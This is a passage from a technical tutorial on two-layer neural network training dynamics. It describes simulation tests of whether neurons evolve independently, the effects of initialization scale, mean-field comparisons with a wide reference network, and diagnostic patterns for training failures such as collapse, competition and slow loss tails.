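Glasgow and colleagues avoid it by keeping every neuron on the unit sphere with a fixed output weight, so a rare neuron can't contribute more than any other. In the 2026 paper, the condition that $S$ is finite keeps the weights bounded under standard smoothness assumptions, so Glasgow and Bruna expect their result to hold when the output weights also train, but they have not checked every detail of that proof.

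## Testing the assumption in a simulation

The constants in most of these theorems are too large for us to tell whether a particular network meets their conditions, but we can test both kinds of independence directly in a simulation. We can train the same neurons with and without the interaction term and compare their paths to see whether each neuron moves as if it were alone. We can also vary the network's width to see whether the neurons interact only through their average.

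### Joint and isolated copies

Make two identical copies of the initial network and train them side by side:

1. Train the joint copy on the usual loss.
2. Train the isolated copy on the target term alone. For the squared loss, replace the residual $y-f$ with $y$ in every gradient. For a softmax classifier with $K$ classes, replace every predicted probability with $1/K$.
3. Give both copies the same examples in the same order, with the same step sizes.
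4. At regular intervals, record the angle between each joint neuron and its isolated twin, along with both lengths.
5. At the same moments, compute the interaction term and the target term for every joint neuron at its current weights, and record the ratio of their sizes.

The test needs a criterion for breakdown that is set before the run, such as the first time that 5% of the pairs are more than 10° apart. The isolated-neuron argument is safe if the neurons align before then.

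The average ratio can be small even when some important neurons have large ratios. If 990 neurons have a ratio of 0.01 and ten have a ratio of 2, the average is only 0.03, but those ten may be the only ones that would have learned a rare feature. It also helps to split both terms into a part along the neuron's weight vector, which changes its length, and a perpendicular part, which changes its direction. In the standard-initialization network of Zhou and colleagues, the early interaction is strong but changes almost only the vectors' length, so a test that measures only angles would miss it.

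Two other effects can distort the comparison. A neuron that starts near the boundary between two basins can separate from its twin after a tiny disturbance. Training a second isolated copy with starting directions rotated by 0.1° identifies such neurons. The optimizer can also couple the isolated neurons. Muon and clipping by the length of the whole gradient do this, but Adam does not, because it rescales each weight's step separately.

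For a linear teacher, Tsikouras and colleagues could solve the isolated equations, so they compared the trained network with a formula instead of a second simulation. In their 20-dimensional runs, the median error in a neuron's predicted share of the output was at most about 9% at every width. In a separate run with 1,000 neurons, every neuron was within 3° of its predicted direction from step 4,340 onward, and the loss first fell below $10^{-6}$ at step 6,440.

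These measurements are needed even when the loss is zero. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that, for any angle below 90°, a network with four or more neurons can fit the linear teacher exactly while every neuron points at that angle from its predicted direction.

### One step by hand

Take the two-ReLU teacher with $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, and fix all output weights at 1. Let the student neurons be $w_1=(s,0)$ and $w_2=(0,s)$, which have the correct directions but possibly the wrong length. If a neuron $v$ is at angle $\theta$ to $w_1$, then

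$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(v\cdot x)\,\mathbf 1\{w_1\cdot x>0\}\,x\big]=\frac{1}{2\pi}\big[(\pi-\theta)\,v+\|v\|\sin\theta\;\omega_1\big],$$

where $\omega_1$ is the direction of $w_1$. Adding the two teacher neurons gives a target term of $(0.659,\,0.25)$. Neuron 1's own output contributes $(0.5s,\,0)$ to the interaction term, and neuron 2's output contributes $(0.159s,\,0.25s)$. The interaction term is therefore exactly $s$ times the target term, and the joint neuron's velocity is $(1-s)(0.659,\,0.25)$.

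With $s=0.1$ and a time step of 0.01, the joint neuron moves to $(0.1059,\,0.00225)$ and turns by 1.22°. Its isolated copy moves to $(0.1066,\,0.0025)$ and turns by 1.34°, so their directions differ by 0.13° after one step. Neuron 2 moves as a mirror image. The table shows the results for other lengths $s$, with a time step of $s/10$.

| Length $s$ | Interaction divided by target | Joint neuron turns | Isolated neuron turns |
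|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.33° | 1.34° |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.22° | 1.34° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69° | 1.34° |
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 1.34° |

At $s=1$, the joint network fits the teacher exactly, so its weights do not change, while the isolated neurons turn away from the correct directions and toward the bisector. The ratio is proportional to $s$ rather than $s^2$ because the output weights do not shrink along with the input weights.

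### Changing the initialization scale

Next, repeat the comparison at several initialization scales $\varepsilon$, with the same starting directions each time. If both layers train, a small ReLU neuron's length eventually grows like $\varepsilon e^{gt}$, where $g$ is the slope of its logarithm over time. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 should therefore delay the breakdown by about

$$\frac{\ln 10}{g}\approx\frac{2.3}{g}.$$

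For a linear teacher, $g=\tfrac12$ and the delay is 4.6 units of time. For the 25-cluster target in the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues, $g$ is at most 0.0019, so the delay is at least about 1,200 units. The isolated directions do not depend on $\varepsilon$, so one isolated run covers every scale.

The right comparison for the measured delay is $2.3/g$, not the breakdown time. In the earlier example with information exponent 4, the output became significant at about $t=1{,}305$, and the aligned neuron grew at rate ¼. A tenfold smaller $\varepsilon$ would increase that time by only 9.2 units, or 0.7%. New random starting directions would change it by much more and hide the delay.

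If the breakdown time does not move at all, look for another cause:

- **Fixed output weights.** The neurons then grow at a speed that does not depend on their size. In the two-ReLU example of Li and colleagues, the neurons stop collapsing and begin to separate at a length of 0.305. Reducing their starting length from 0.01 to 0.001 delays this by only 0.012 units of time.
- **Adam.** Its early steps have nearly the same size however small the gradient is, so small weights do not grow exponentially.
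- **An output bias.** It fits the average label at a speed that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so the output becomes large while the neurons are still small. Centering the labels first removes this effect.
- **Numerical error.** Halve the time step and check whether the breakdown time changes.

An exact check can also catch programming errors. In a bias-free ReLU network trained by gradient flow, each neuron can be replaced with four copies whose input and output weights are half the original's. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original neuron's output, so the larger network's output matches the original network's throughout training.

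### A narrow network inside a wide one

Independence in the mean-field sense needs a different test, because neurons can interact strongly and still follow nearly the same paths at every large width. Since nobody can simulate an infinitely wide network, Glasgow and colleagues used a very wide one as a reference. They started each narrower network with a subset of the reference network's neurons, so that each of its neurons had a match in the reference, and trained all the networks on the same batches. They then measured the average squared difference between each narrower network's output and the reference's, and the average distance between matched neurons.

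The narrow networks had between 4,096 and 32,768 neurons, and the reference had 65,536. Training used mini-batches from 65,536 examples, with a step size of 0.01 or occasionally less for Gaussian inputs and up to 0.05 for inputs of ±1. Glasgow and colleagues ran each experiment three times. They tested six targets, most of which do not meet all the conditions of their theorem:

| Target | Student activation | Input dimension | Conditions that fail or are in doubt |
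|---|---|---|---|
| $h_4$ along one direction | $h_4$ | 32 | None |
| $h_4$ averaged over a circle of directions | $h_4$ | 64 | Local strong convexity |
| $0.8h_4+0.6h_6$ along one direction | $h_4+h_6$ | 32 | Local strong convexity, symmetry |
| $h_4$ along six random directions | $h_4$ | 64 | Symmetry, possibly low average sensitivity |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with inputs of ±1 | Smoothed ReLU | 32 | Symmetry, possibly low average sensitivity |
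| $0.25x_1+0.75x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with inputs of ±1 | Smoothed ReLU | 64 | Symmetry, low average sensitivity |

For all six targets, the squared output difference fell at least as fast as $1/m$ as the narrow network's width $m$ increased. It also decreased almost steadily during training. The square of the average distance between matched neurons fell like $1/m$ too, but grew roughly linearly with training time. Glasgow and colleagues looked for a multi-index target (one that depends on several directions) for which propagation of chaos fails, but found none.

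A small output difference is enough to conclude that the narrow network's loss is close to the reference network's. Conclusions about individual features also require matched neurons in the two networks to stay close. Glasgow and colleagues do not expect them to stay close forever when the best arrangement is a continuous spread of neurons, as on the circle, even if the outputs stay close.

### The limits of a finite reference

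A finite reference has sampling error of its own. At initialization, the output is an average over independent neurons, so its squared distance from the infinite-width output is about $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one neuron's output. The expected squared difference between a narrow network and a reference of width $M$ that contains it is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1m-\frac1M\Big).$$

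With $M=65{,}536$, the measured error is 94% of the true error at $m=4{,}096$ but only 50% at $m=32{,}768$. The measured error would therefore fall by a factor of 15 between these widths, while the true error falls by a factor of 8. Multiplying each measurement by $M/(M-m)$ corrects for this at initialization, but only approximately later in training. This underestimation may partly explain why some measured errors fell faster than $1/m$.

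A finite reference network also lacks the rare, well-aligned neurons that an infinite network contains. Using 16 times as many neurons typically raises the best initial alignment with a given feature by only about a fifth. If neurons can grow without limit, two finite networks may therefore closely match each other even though the infinite network learns much faster than either.

Tests at a single dimension also cannot show how the required width grows with the dimension. Glasgow and colleagues note that they did not systematically vary the dimension or the training time, so their results support a polynomial width requirement but do not establish it. A stronger test would double the dimension several times and train to the same loss each time.

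### Recognizing each failure

Each of the failures described earlier leaves a recognizable pattern in the records:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons point in one direction and the loss levels off | The target term favors an average direction | Keep the interaction term and analyze the escape from the saddle; if there is no escape, change the initialization or activation |
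| Neurons have aligned, but some features have none | Small basins, too few neurons or unsuitable output signs | Estimate the basin sizes, then add neurons or let the output signs adapt |
| Some neurons grow while others shrink, and the total squared length stays nearly constant | Competition to fit the same part of the target | Write equations for the mass of each group; consider weight decay |
| The loss falls as a power of time | Surplus neurons on one feature, or many features of decreasing strength | Use adaptive steps for surplus neurons; analyze many features by their learning times |

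The joint-versus-isolated test can miss neurons collapsing onto one direction, because both copies collapse in the same way. It helps to also record the angles between different neurons in the joint network and compare their common direction with $\mathbb{E}[y\,x]$. Tilting half of the neurons slightly in one direction and the other half in the opposite direction can test whether a plateau is a saddle. If the loss falls, as it does for the two-ReLU teacher, the plateau is a saddle. If the loss stays the same, as on Boursier and Flammarion's three-point dataset, longer training may not help.

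If the joint network misses a feature, the first step is to check whether isolated neurons find it. If they do, interaction is responsible. If they don't, the feature's basin may be too small for the current width. Isolated neurons can run separately, so it is easy to simulate many of them. If none of 10,000 reaches the feature, its basin probability is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. For 25 features and a 1% chance of failure, the coverage formula then gives a width of more than 26,000 neurons.

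Adding neurons helps only if some of them can reach the feature. In the single-neuron experiments of *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, student neurons that started with the wrong output sign never matched the teacher. Neurons that started too far from the teacher turned away from it.

A high loss can also mean that the features are present but have the wrong output weights. Freezing the hidden weights and refitting the output layer can check for this. When Abedsoltan and colleagues kept only the active neurons of their ReLU network, the test error rose from 0.054 to 0.085. Refitting the output weights brought it back to 0.054.

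**Competition.** Shrinkage alone does not prove that neurons compete, because weight decay and an unsuitable output sign can also shrink a neuron. Giving both copies the same weight decay and looking for neurons that shrink only in the joint network helps separate competition from these other causes. In Zhou and colleagues' two-group illustration, a weight decay of 0.1 eventually halves the losing group's mass every 76 units of time. Without weight decay, each halving takes about twice as long as the one before.

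A slow tail in the loss can come from surplus neurons on one feature or from many features learned in sequence. With surplus neurons on a single ReLU feature, the loss $L$ falls like $t^{-3}$, so a plot of $L^{-1/3}$ against time is a straight line no matter when the tail begins. In Ren and colleagues' model of many features with power-law strengths, the loss always falls more slowly than $t^{-2}$. The neurons' directions also distinguish the two cases, because surplus neurons group tightly around one feature, while in sequential learning a neuron aligns with each feature at a different time.

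For long runs, the time integral of the square root of the loss is also worth recording, because the uniform-in-time bound of Glasgow and Bruna requires it to stay finite. They tracked this integral up to $t=512$ in a ReLU network of 32,768 neurons, for four targets of different smoothness. In two dimensions, it kept growing for the least smooth target and leveled off for the others. In 128 dimensions, it leveled off for all four.

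Such a plot cannot settle borderline cases. If the loss is $(1+t)^{-2}$, the integral is 6.2 at $t=512$ and grows without bound. If the loss is $(1+t)^{-2.1}$, the integral is 5.4 at $t=512$ and approaches 20. The two curves look much alike over this period, but only the second satisfies the theorem's condition.
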